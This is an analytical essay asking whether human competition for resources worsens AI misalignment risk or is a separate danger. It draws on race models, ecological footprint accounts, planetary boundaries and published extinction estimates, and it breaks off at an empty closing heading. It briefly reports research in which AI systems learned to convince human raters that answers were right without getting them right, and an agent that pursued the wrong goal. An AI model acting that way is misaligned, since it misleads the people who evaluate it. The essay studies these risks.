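# Does competition for resources among humans make AI misalignment risk worse, or is it a different risk?

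## What the question asks

People, companies and states compete for energy, minerals, land and computer chips. Some writers think this competition threatens humanity more than artificial intelligence (AI) does. Others worry that competition makes AI more dangerous, because a developer who fears losing to a rival may build a system that nobody can control. Writers often conflate the two claims, but either could be true without the other. For example, states could fight a ruinous war over water even if advanced AI didn't exist, and a company with plenty of energy could still lose control of its AI through carelessness.

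### Misalignment, compute and the AI race

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern system on data and feedback, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways misalignment can arise. One is that developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from people made AI systems better at convincing them that an answer was right, but no better at finding right answers. The other is that the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

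Bengio and colleagues use "misalignment" more broadly, to include conflict with the intentions of users or society. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates misuse from misalignment. If a government orders an AI weapon and the weapon does exactly what its engineers built it to do, the danger comes from the government, and better alignment would not remove it.

An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future. Bengio and colleagues think AI could escape control on that scale only if it had the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the access and opportunity to do so. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous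 behaviour.

The main physical input to AI development is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In the baseline scenario, a developer at full speed gives half its compute to capability research and 5% to safety research. Gan assumes these shares, but real developers face the same trade-off, because a chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next model at the same time.

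An AI race is a contest in which the first developer to reach a capability wins a prize and safety work slows developers down. The prize is what the winner gains over the others, such as market leadership or military advantage. The second condition matters because a developer who could make systems safe without giving anything up would have no reason to skimp on safety, however large the prize. The safety tax is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. Bengio and colleagues give a commercial example in which a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

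The hurried company cuts into its safety margin, which is the testing, research, time and spare capacity that stand between a system in use and a catastrophe. A thinner margin is a reason for worry, but it doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that capability can grow faster than people's means of controlling it while the existing safeguards remain adequate, and that an unchanging arrangement may already be unsafe.

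Some definitions of competition assume an answer to this question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as a rush for strategic or economic advantage that increases the risk of unsafe releases. This is a reasonable label for a concern, but it makes competition increase the risk by definition, when the question is whether it actually does.

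### Goods, inputs and position

Resource competition is rivalry over something one party can have only if another goes without. A loaf of bread, a shipment of computer chips and a gold medal all fit this definition, but increasing the supply affects competition for each very differently.

Bread stands for goods that people want to consume, such as housing, petrol and meat. A larger supply eases competition for them, at least until demand grows to match. The fear that humanity is using up the Earth is mostly about these goods and the waste they leave behind.

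People want chips, copper and electricity for what they can make with them, so rivalry over these inputs depends on how much there is, how fast suppliers can add more and whether buyers can switch to something else. Scarcity here means that demand for an input exceeds supply at the going price, or that the price rises sharply. Buyers can compete hard for an input that is not scarce, as when two companies bid for the same site and the loser takes another one nearby.

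The medal stands for being first, and no factory can make a second first place. Economists call such things positional goods. The usual illustration is the Tuscan town of San Gimignano, where medieval families built some eighty towers to display their standing. Each taller tower lowered the rank of its neighbours. Cheaper stone would have made the towers taller but left the families just as envious.

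AI races are mostly about towers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between two economies by writing the security of economy i as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

U<sub>i</sub> = m<sub>i</sub> − ψm<sub>j</sub>

Here m is capability and ψ > 0 measures the strength of the rivalry. Suppose ψ = 1, with one side at 10 and the other at 8. The leader's security is 2. If both sides slow down and lose 5 points of capability each, it is still 2, but if only the leader slows down, it falls to −3. That difference drives the race, even though the formula has no term for the price of electricity or the stock of chips.

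Gan's model is a more detailed example of the same thing. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and they race anyway because the prize depends on who arrives when. Scarcity matters only in that each developer's compute is finite at any moment, which is why safety work can slow a developer down at all. The developers do not take chips from one another. Among the earlier AI race models that Gan lists, one by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) focuses on the value of arriving first, while one by Jensen and colleagues (2023) is an exception because it deals with the price of compute.

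A race model can therefore show that rivalry for first place is dangerous without showing whether scarcity of energy or chips is. Someone who cites such a model as evidence that competition for resources will end in an AI catastrophe is confusing two kinds of competition.

The three objects are connected in practice. Consumers' demand for AI services raises the demand for chips, and a government may buy up chips or block their sale more to keep a rival behind than because it needs them. In that case, an input becomes a means to position. But abundance could end competition for inputs without ending competition for position. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention the hope that growth driven by AI might largely end scarcity as a source of conflict. They still expect an intense arms race if states believe that the first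 to build an AI far beyond human ability could dominate the world.

### Misalignment risk as a product

To say that competition makes misalignment risk "worse" is vague until one says which quantity goes up. Fix a period, say the next twenty years, and let

risk = B × M × U

where B is the chance that someone builds a system capable of causing a catastrophe in that period; M is the chance that this system is misaligned, given the safety effort its developers made; and U is the chance that the failure goes uncorrected until it is too late. The three correspond roughly to the capability, propensity and deployment that Bengio and colleagues require for loss of control. With invented values of 50% for B, 40% for M and 50% for U, the risk is 10%.

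The three chances can be multiplied even if they are not independent, because each is conditional on the one before it. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about conditional probabilities in general. They also warn against multiplying together every property that sounds dangerous. If "persistence" is one of the factors, a system that does not persist scores zero, even though a single act by a short-lived system might do lasting harm. B, M and U avoid this problem because the catastrophe in question requires all three events. But U has to cover slow failures, such as a gradual handover of decisions that people can no longer reverse, as well as sudden ones.

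Competition can raise each factor. Rivals may build sooner, and more of them may try, which raises B. They may move compute and staff from safety to capability, which raises M. They may also give a system wide permissions and connect it to important infrastructure before they understand it, which raises U. Bengio and colleagues expect this last pressure wherever limits on access are costly or slow to develop. Because the factors multiply, raising each by about a quarter, to 63%, 50.4% and 63%, would double the risk to 20%. Someone tracking only one factor might think little had changed.

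Changes in the factors can also offset each other. Suppose a chip shortage cuts B from 50% to 30%, and anxious developers respond by cutting safety work, which raises M from 40% to 60%. If U stays the same, the risk falls from 10% to 9%. Someone who heard only about the cut in safety work might wrongly conclude that the shortage had raised the risk. Competition makes misalignment risk worse if it raises the product, and a rise in one factor is evidence of that but not proof.

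According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Defense in depth*, when the total risk is the product of the chances that a threat gets past each layer of protection, halving any one of those chances halves the total risk. Better ways to shut down a faulty system would therefore reduce the risk even if nobody could slow the race.

All three chances depend on the length of the period. Researchers who care about timing instead use the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year.

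### Four ways the dangers can be related

Competition could also create a danger that has nothing to do with AI, such as a war over resources that permanently ends civilisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from misalignment is 10%, the risk from the other danger is 2%, and the two are independent, so the occurrence of one would not change the probability of the other. The chance of escaping both is 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882, so the total risk is 11.8%. In this example, competition is a different risk because it adds 1.8 percentage points to the total without changing the product B × M × U.

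Suppose instead that competition brings the same 2% danger and also doubles the misalignment risk to 20%. The chance of escaping both is 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784, so the total risk is 21.6%. Most of the increase comes from the higher misalignment risk. Preventing every resource war would lower the total only to 20%, while removing competition's effect on misalignment would lower it to 11.8%.

The proportions depend entirely on the starting values. A misalignment risk of 2% and a separate 20% risk from resource conflict also give a combined risk of 21.6%. If competition had doubled the misalignment risk from 1% to 2%, the doubling would account for 0.8 points of that total. So someone can believe that competition makes misalignment much worse and still think resource conflict is the larger problem.

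Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the philosopher Toby Ord's distinction between an existential risk, which threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk factor, which makes such a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. Their standard example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which might push governments towards more dangerous weapons. They also count a growing sense of an AI arms race as a risk factor, because it could discourage safety precautions and hinder cooperation between countries.

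The same competition can make misalignment risk worse and also create a different risk. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China: a rival may get ahead, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. The race makes loss of control more likely because the racers neglect safety, and the possible war is a separate danger.

The 2% and the 10% can be meaningfully added only if they refer to the same kind of outcome. A famine that kills millions and then ends is horrific, but it does not belong in a total of existential catastrophes. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds it unclear how plausible environmental degradation is as a cause of extinction. The review also argues that a civilisation that deals with such threats will be better able to meet others. If so, ecological damage might matter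 less as a separate risk than through its effect on U, because it would leave people with less money, trust and attention when an AI system fails.

There are two possibilities besides "worse" and "different". One is that both dangers have a common cause. For example, relations between the great powers might be equally likely to be hostile or calm over the period. If they were hostile, states would scramble for resources and also hurry their AI programmes, so the risk of misalignment would be 18% and that of the other danger 4%. If they were calm, the figures would be 2% and zero. The averages are again 10% and 2%, and the total, 11.6%, is almost the same as for independent dangers, but the remedies differ. Ending only the scramble for resources would leave misalignment at 10%, because the hostility would remain. Securing calm relations would reduce the total to 2%.

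The other possibility is that scarcity lowers misalignment risk by slowing development. If a shortage of compute halves B from 50% to 25%, misalignment risk falls to 5%. Adding the 2% risk of a resource war brings the total to 6.9%, still less than the 10% in a world with no resource competition. However, a delay may only push the catastrophe into the next period. In Gan's model, a delay lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes people for longer to dangerous systems at the levels already reached. If researchers learn nothing about safety in the meantime, the extra months can add to the risk. More expensive compute may also reduce the safety research that would make a delay useful.

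Competition and careless AI development tend to occur together, but that isn't enough to tell the four apart, since a common cause would produce the same pattern. The most useful evidence would come from events that change one kind of competition and leave the others alone. Suppose a fire closes a large chip factory, which makes compute scarce but doesn't change the prize for being first. If developers then take longer over each new model and do at least as much safety work on it, scarcity is acting as a brake. If they take compute from testing to keep their training runs on schedule, M is rising, and the question is whether B has fallen enough to offset the rise. If neither pace nor safety work changes much but governments begin to threaten one another over the remaining chips, the dangers look separate.

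If tension between governments causes both the dispute over resources and the rush to develop AI, better relations would ease both problems, whereas a new mine or power station that eased the dispute would leave AI developers as hurried as before. To test the effect of position, a government could split a large contract among several developers instead of giving all of it to the fastest. If they then tested for longer, that would show that competition for first place had been reducing their safety margin, whatever chips cost at the time. Experimenters can vary position more directly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged behind showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option, which is evidence about the effect of rank but not of scarcity.

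Nobody can count existential catastrophes, so all such evidence bears on the factors and never on their product. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that support for one step in a chain of failures does not automatically support the rest. For example, a company's internal records might show that it skipped tests under pressure from a rival. That would establish that safety effort fell, but it would take other evidence to show that the tests would have caught a misaligned system and that the company could not have withdrawn the system afterwards.

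## The argument that overconsumption is the greater danger

Ecologists have warned for more than half a century that people could destroy the natural systems that keep them alive. They call the danger overshoot, meaning that humanity uses renewable resources and fills waste sinks, such as the atmosphere, faster than the Earth restores them. Overshoot can last a long time because people can draw down what nature has accumulated.

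Someone who thinks that overshoot threatens humanity more than misaligned AI does has to defend four claims:

1. Humanity is in overshoot.
2. Overshoot will end in collapse unless people consume much less.
3. The collapse would be an existential catastrophe or something close to it.
4. Such a collapse is likelier than a catastrophe from misaligned AI, or will come sooner.

The evidence for overshoot itself is good, but it gets weaker with each further claim.

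### Rees's version

William Rees, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, has made this case for decades. In *Overshoot*, Rees (2023) calls overshoot "a genuine existential threat" and climate change only one symptom of it. Carbon dioxide is the largest waste product of industrial economies by weight. Rees thinks it is building up because too many people consume and pollute too much, which is also why soils are degrading and aquifers are running down. In two centuries, the population has grown eightfold, the world economy a hundredfold and fossil energy use more than 1,300-fold.

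Rees thinks evolution is partly to blame. Human brains developed in small groups with simple surroundings, so people look for single causes and mechanical fixes. He sees enthusiasm for renewable energy as an example. By his calculation, replacing 45% of fossil fuel use with electricity by 2030 would require installing 1.2 times the world's existing stock of wind and solar power every year for seven years. Even if this were done, he argues, consumption would keep growing and overshoot would continue. He wants the economy to shrink, mostly in rich countries, and the population to fall to around two billion.

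Rees is less definite about how overshoot would end. He describes a growing threat to the survival of the species, "or at least" of modern industrial society, that "may well play out by century's end". These outcomes are very different, because industrial society could break down and still leave hundreds of millions of people alive.

### What a footprint measures

The usual evidence for overshoot comes from ecological footprint accounts, which Rees helped to invent in the 1990s. Global Footprint Network (2026), which developed the standard method, describes it as bookkeeping based on the conservation of mass. York University (2025), which now produces the national accounts, defines the footprint as the area people use for growing food, harvesting renewable materials, and buildings and roads, plus the forest they would need to absorb their carbon emissions. Biocapacity is the area available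 to meet those demands. Both are measured in global hectares, which are hectares of world-average productivity.

Forest products show how the calculation works. The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), a group that campaigns for an economy that does not grow, sets out simplified equations in CASSE's *Surprising Assumptions When Estimating the Ecological Footprint*:

footprint = (harvest ÷ yield) × Y × E

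biocapacity = (growth ÷ yield) × Y × E

Dividing tonnes of wood by the national yield in tonnes per hectare converts the wood into an area of land. Y adjusts for how productive a country's forests are by world standards, and E for how productive forest is compared with other land. Suppose a country's forests grow by 100 million tonnes a year, loggers fell 60 million, the yield is 2 tonnes per hectare, and Y and E are both 1. The footprint is 30 million hectares and the biocapacity is 50 million, so the forests are in surplus. If loggers felled 150 million tonnes, the footprint would be 75 million hectares and the country would be overcutting.

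Global Footprint Network's *What the Ecological Footprint measures* puts the world's 2025 footprint at 21.7 billion global hectares and its biocapacity at 12.2 billion, a ratio of about 1.8. The network's *Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Falls on July 30* (2026) gives a ratio of 1.73 for 2026, often expressed as humanity using 1.73 Earths. Dividing 365 days by 1.73 gives the date of Earth Overshoot Day, July 30, the 211th day of the year.

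Earth Overshoot Day fell six days later in 2026 than in 2025, but overshoot had not eased. According to Global Footprint Network's *How the Date of Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Was Calculated* (2026), data revisions, mainly a higher estimate of how much carbon the ocean absorbs, moved the date eight days later, while real deterioration moved it two days earlier.

Carbon accounts for the entire global deficit. In *Does the Shoe Fit?*, Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues (2013) separated the 2008 accounts into six kinds of land and found no substantial deficit in cropland, grazing land, forest, fishing grounds or built-up land. Without carbon, biocapacity exceeded the footprint by about 45%.

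To calculate the carbon part, the accountants take the year's emissions and subtract the share the ocean absorbs, 28% in those accounts. They divide the rest by the amount a hectare of average forest takes up, 0.97 tonnes of carbon a year. The result is the area of a hypothetical forest, and it depends heavily on the assumed uptake rate. Blomqvist and colleagues point out that at 2.6 tonnes per hectare, a rate many plantations exceed, the entire global overshoot disappears.

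*The Shoe Fits, but the Footprint is Larger than Earth* (Rees and Wackernagel, 2013) gives a total footprint of 18.2 billion global hectares for 2008, against a biocapacity of 12 billion. Carbon made up 55% of the footprint, or about 10 billion. If a hectare of forest absorbs 2.6 tonnes of carbon a year, the carbon part shrinks to 3.7 billion and the total to 11.9 billion. Old-growth forest often gives off as much carbon as it takes up, so a calculation based on it would make the footprint almost infinite.

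Rees and Wackernagel reply that they use the rate at which forests actually absorb carbon, not the rate that plantations might achieve. If the average were 2.6 tonnes, carbon dioxide would not be accumulating in the air. They add that cropland never shows a global deficit because farmers cannot harvest more land than exists, so the accounts would balance even if every field were losing its soil. Consistent world data on soil loss and overfishing do not exist, and Rees and Wackernagel expect such data would make the deficit larger. Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues (2013), in *The Ecological Footprint Remains a Misleading Metric of Global Sustainability*, answer that the measured overshoot still consists entirely of carbon emissions restated as hypothetical forest.

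Both sides accept that carbon is accumulating and that the accounts miss much of the damage to soils and fisheries. So humanity is in overshoot on carbon, and probably in other respects that the accounts do not capture. But "1.73 Earths" does not mean that people eat 73% more food than the land can grow.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with Rees's view of clean energy. Without its carbon component, the 2008 footprint would have been 8.2 billion global hectares, well under the 12 billion available. Rees and Wackernagel grant that a crash programme of renewable energy and tree planting would reduce the measured deficit. Rees could answer that mining and construction do harm that the accounts leave out. That may be true, but the accounts can't then be used to measure that harm.

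### Seven boundaries out of nine

The planetary boundaries framework provides broader evidence because researchers do not have to convert every kind of damage into land. It sets a limit for each of nine processes that keep the Earth's environment stable. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* for 2026 counts seven limits as breached: climate, living ecosystems, land use, fresh water, ocean acidity, the flow of nutrients such as nitrogen, and "novel entities", which include synthetic chemicals and plastics. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that climate, ecosystems, nutrients and novel entities are already in the high-risk zone.

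All seven breached boundaries are at their worst recorded values, according to Thompson's *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* (2026). Carbon dioxide, for example, has reached 426 parts per million, up from 280 before the industrial revolution and above the 350 that many scientists consider safe. The other two measures, the ozone layer and the load of fine particles in the air, have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying ozone, so a common rule has reduced at least one form of overshoot without shrinking the economy as a whole.

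The boundaries mark a growing risk of leaving the conditions in which civilisation developed, not the point at which farming fails or states break down. Thompson quotes the Earth scientist Katherine Richardson, who compares crossing a boundary to having high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but does not guarantee one.

### How many people the Earth can support

*Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the Earth can sustain about 2.5 billion people, less than a third of those now alive.

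They begin with the growth rate of the population in each year,

r = ln(N<sub>t+1</sub> / N<sub>t</sub>)

where N<sub>t</sub> is the number of people in year t. They then fit a straight line, r = a + bN, to see whether growth speeds up or slows down as the population rises. From 1800 to 1949 b was positive, so more people meant faster growth. The 1950s show no clear pattern. Since 1962 b has been negative, and the line accounts for about 95% of the variation in growth. A negative b implies that growth will stop when N = −a/b. Taking the middle of the paper's ranges, with a at 0.0285 and b at −0.0024 per billion people, growth stops at 11.9 billion. The authors' own range is 11.7 to 12.4 billion, at some time between 2067 and 2076.

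They regard that as a maximum, reachable only by running down nature's stocks. To estimate a sustainable population, they take the highest growth rate before 1950, about 1.1% a year, and calculate a corresponding population of 2.47 billion. Their second method uses the footprint. If humanity uses 1.7 Earths and ought to use half of one, the population is 1.7 ÷ 0.5 = 3.4 times the sustainable number, which is therefore 8 billion ÷ 3.4 = 2.35 billion.

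The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the second answer depends on the target. Limiting consumption to one whole Earth would end overshoot as the accounts define it, and the same calculation with that target gives 4.7 billion. The stricter target reflects a defensible preference for leaving room for other species.

A different difficulty with the first method is that growth slowed after the 1960s because women had fewer children, while life expectancy kept rising. This is not what one would expect of a species running out of food. Haubrock, a critic, similarly argued that the slowdown fits the demographic transition, the change from large families and early deaths to small families and long lives. In *Reply to comment*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) answer that this theory describes the change without explaining it, and that crowding can slow growth by making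 children more expensive to raise, as well as by causing famine. They concede that any figure for a "sustainable" population depends on value judgements, and that their correlations with temperature and emissions do not prove causation. Their answer shows only that environmental limits could have contributed to the slowdown.

Bradshaw and colleagues cite an earlier review of 94 other estimates from 51 studies, which range from 650 million to 288 billion people, with a median of 7.7 billion. In their own fitted line, the population rises to about 12 billion and levels off, with no collapse. They warn that climate change could break this pattern sooner, but the line itself doesn't imply that it will.

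### Whether overshoot ends in collapse

A simple example shows how a collapse could happen. Suppose a forest holds 2,000 tonnes of wood and grows by 5% a year, so loggers could take 100 tonnes a year indefinitely. If they take 150 instead, the forest shrinks, and because a smaller forest grows less wood, it shrinks faster every year. Buyers still get 150 tonnes a year for 22 years, but in the 23rd year fewer than 80 tonnes are left to cut.

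The forest might survive if wood became expensive as it ran low and buyers switched to brick or steel. Much of the dispute about collapse is over how far prices and invention can protect the whole economy in the same way.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, used a computer model that linked population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, the risk researcher Kemp (2023) reports that every run with unchecked growth ended in a collapse of industrial output and population. He also cites a study that revisited the model about thirty years later and found that it fitted the trends since 1972 remarkably well.

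The model's good fit so far is weaker evidence of a coming collapse than it seems. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared newer data with four of the model's scenarios and found that two fitted best. In one, the world has twice the resources of the original run and still collapses. In the other, rapid technical progress turns the collapse into a milder decline. The two scenarios had barely separated by then, so the data could not distinguish between them. Kemp suspects that nobody can settle the debate, because no evidence can rule out future inventions or confirm a collapse before it starts. That seems too pessimistic, because a scenario with dates can be proved wrong, for instance if industrial output keeps rising through the decades in which it should fall.

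Optimists prefer to cite a bet that Paul Ehrlich, a co-author of the 2026 carrying-capacity paper, lost to the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich had predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Cribb, in *too many people*, treats that book and *The Limits to Growth* as forerunners of the 2026 paper. In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to name raw materials that would become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. By 1990 the population had grown by some 800 million, but all five metals were cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

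Simon had some luck with the dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time. But neither result is much evidence about overshoot. When metals run short, their owners charge more and buyers look for substitutes. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so a factory can emit carbon dioxide for free unless a government intervenes. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on fifteen trends including global temperature and carbon dioxide. Simon declined because he was willing to bet on human welfare but not on physical conditions.

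On welfare, the record since then has mostly supported Simon. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that absolute poverty and child mortality are falling and that people are mostly living longer, although undernutrition rose by about 30% between 2017 and 2021. They argue that the gains depended on fossil fuels. The welfare figures can't refute this argument, because the buyers of wood in the invented forest would have had equally good figures in year 20.

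Older collapses suggest that environmental stress is dangerous mainly to societies that are already in trouble. Kemp reports that droughts and small changes in climate seem to have contributed to the fall of dozens of states. But the Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of breakdown. By the time of another, similar drought, war and inequality had weakened the city, and it fell into a rapid and lasting crisis. So overshoot makes collapse more likely but not inevitable.

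### From collapse to extinction

A society collapses when it loses much of its population and its institutions stop working. Humanity goes extinct only when the last person dies. Most of the literature on overshoot is about collapse, and it often uses the word "existential" for both collapse and extinction.

Kemp says nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could cause human extinction, but he takes the possibility seriously. By his reading of the climate research, doubling greenhouse gas concentrations has an 18% chance of causing at least 4.5°C of warming, and one analysis found that 5.2°C would probably cause a mass extinction of species. But people live in deserts and in the Arctic, and a mass extinction need not include humans. Kemp also notes that, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), human activity has virtually no chance of causing a runaway greenhouse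 effect, the process that made Venus so hot.

Kemp illustrates how extinction might happen with a story set in 2075. The world has warmed by 4°C, partly because machine learning used more energy than expected. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Other countries object, fake videos feed unrest, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war ends the spraying, so the survivors of the nuclear winter face decades of warming at great speed. Fish stocks have already declined, and a modified smallpox virus has escaped from a laboratory. The last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

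The story depends on a war, a failed technical fix and an engineered disease as well as a hot planet. Without the war, billions of people might survive. Kemp concludes that no single hazard is likely to kill everyone directly, and that a more equal and cooperative world might get through the same environmental conditions. This is a serious problem for the claim that overshoot is the greater danger. Ecological damage is one of several causes in the story, and it mainly makes the others worse.

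A collapse could be existential without killing everyone if the survivors could never rebuild. One reason Kemp gives for why they might not is that earlier generations have used up the easily reached coal and oil, and the rest takes too much energy to extract. That may be the best argument for counting a collapse as existential. Still, survivors would inherit scrap metal, books and dams, and it is hard to say how much coal they would need.

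Kemp objects that one definition of existential risk requires humanity to reach the highest level of technology it can, perhaps including the settlement of space. By that standard, a world that deliberately stopped growing would be an existential catastrophe, even if its two billion people lived comfortably for a million years. Kemp takes this as a sign that the definition is bad. It would count both Rees's remedy and the catastrophe he fears as existential catastrophes.

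### What "greater" could mean

One danger can be greater than another in at least four ways: it may be more probable, more severe or more imminent, or extra effort may do more to reduce it. The ranking can change depending on which measure is used, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that overshoot has a 20% chance this century of causing a collapse that kills a billion people, that one in fifty such collapses would be permanent, and that misaligned AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone.

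Overshoot is the more probable disaster, at 20% to AI's 3%, but its probability of causing an existential catastrophe is only 0.4%, which is lower than AI's. AI also causes more expected deaths, since a 3% chance of 8 billion deaths gives 240 million, while overshoot's 20% chance of a billion deaths gives 200 million. If the AI risk is 2% instead, its expected deaths fall to 160 million, fewer than overshoot's. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes AI the greater danger in either case.

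Which danger comes first depends on whether we compare when the harm occurs or when the last chance to prevent it passes. Environmental harm has already begun. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from fossil fuels caused 10.2 million early deaths in 2012. A permanent collapse, if one comes, may be many decades off, and a dangerous AI system might arrive well before it. But ecological damage can become irreversible long before its worst effects appear. Kemp reports that about 2°C of warming would probably commit the world to losing the West Antarctic ice sheet, although the ice would take far longer to disappear.

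The value of extra work on a risk may have little to do with the size of that risk. Suppose another billion dollars could cut either the existential risk from overshoot from 0.4% to 0.38% or the risk from AI from 3% to 2.99%. The money would do twice as much good if spent on overshoot, even though overshoot is the much smaller danger. Kemp also thinks governments should adopt most ways of cutting emissions whatever the chance of catastrophe, because they improve health or save money. These are good reasons to spend money on overshoot, but they don't make it the greater threat.

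### Published estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 1,000 from other environmental damage. On those figures, unaligned AI is fifty times as likely to cause such a catastrophe as the two environmental risks combined.

Newer figures exist for AI. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Karger and colleagues ran a 2022 tournament with specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events (*Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). Rollo's *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* collects the personal estimates of several well-known people, which range from close to zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99% (the safety researcher Roman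 Yampolskiy).

| Who | Date | Outcome and period | AI | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% for climate, 0.1% for other damage |
| Superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) | No separate question |
| AI specialists (Karger and colleagues) | 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) | No separate question |
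| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% (median) | No question |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher (in Rollo) | No date given | Extinction, no period given | 10–50% | None |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (in Rollo) | No date given | Extinction, no period given | 10–25% | None |

These numbers do not support a precise ranking. Grace and colleagues asked about disempowerment as well as extinction, so a higher answer is reasonable. The extinction figures also cover misuse of AI, so none isolates misalignment. The respondents differ too. People who choose to work on AI may be unusually impressed by its power, and those who agree to be quoted on extinction may be unusually worried or calm.

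The largest gap is on the environmental side, where the table has only Ord's figures. Kemp criticises them severely. He says Ord never makes clear what "potential" an existential catastrophe would destroy. He also objects to Ord asking whether climate change could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, since people could die out while parts of it remained habitable. And he considers the exact number largely baseless, because even the best forecasters do poorly on questions more than a year ahead. That last criticism applies equally to every AI figure in the table.

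No survey of climate scientists fills the gap. Kemp mentions one in which more than 60% of IPCC authors expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century, but this is not an estimate of how many people would die. He also says that the major scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity do not directly address questions of catastrophe.

The choice of respondents can greatly change how much more dangerous AI appears than environmental damage. Ord puts the combined environmental risk at 0.2% and the risk from AI at 10%, which makes AI fifty times the danger. If the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI replaces Ord's 10%, AI is less than twice the danger, and a modest increase in the environmental estimate would reverse the order. This second comparison mixes different outcomes and should not carry much weight, but it shows that confidence in the ranking depends at least as much on which people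 one trusts about AI as on anything known about ecology.

In the published figures, misaligned AI is a more likely cause of existential catastrophe than environmental damage, though much of the comparison relies on a single author's figures for the environment. Nobody has produced comparable numbers for serious but recoverable disasters.

### Growth as a common root

Some economists don't say which danger is greater, because they think both come from the pursuit of growth. Rollo, who works for CASSE, calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania". In his account, governments and companies treat growth as an end in itself and assume that new technology will do no harm. An AI that could do any job around the clock would raise output enormously, so companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build one before anybody knows how to control it. People drove many species to the brink of extinction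 by taking their land and food, and Rollo argues that a superhuman AI in need of materials and energy might do the same to people.

If Rollo is right, overshoot and misalignment have a common cause, and an economy that stopped growing would be safer from both. The argument has some merit, since investors would put less money into AI if they did not expect vast returns. But Rollo also mentions a geopolitical arms race as a reason for the rush, and a state that wants military advantage will want it whether or not its economy is growing. An end to growth might make some rivalries worse, since in an economy of fixed size one group can get richer only if another gets poorer.

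A single danger can also be addressed without limiting growth. Rollo, who sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, reports that it was the first city to pass a resolution for a moratorium on AI that matches people in every kind of thinking. Such a moratorium would leave most of the economy free to expand. The agreement that protected the ozone layer similarly restricted particular chemicals rather than total output.

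Kemp attributes overshoot to a narrower group. He cites research showing that the richest 10% of people produced 52% of cumulative emissions between 1990 and 2015, and he blames the fossil fuel industry for decades of obstruction. Rees, and Bradshaw and colleagues, put far more emphasis on the number of people. Kemp also disagrees with the many writers who treat climate policy as a contest in which each country waits for the others to pay first. He thinks cleaner energy already benefits the country that adopts it. If so, a country that cuts emissions gains even when its rivals do nothing, whereas an AI developer that slows down for safety may fall behind. Overshoot would then result less from competition than from the political power of a few companies, and ending competition might do little to reduce it.

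### Whether AI would help

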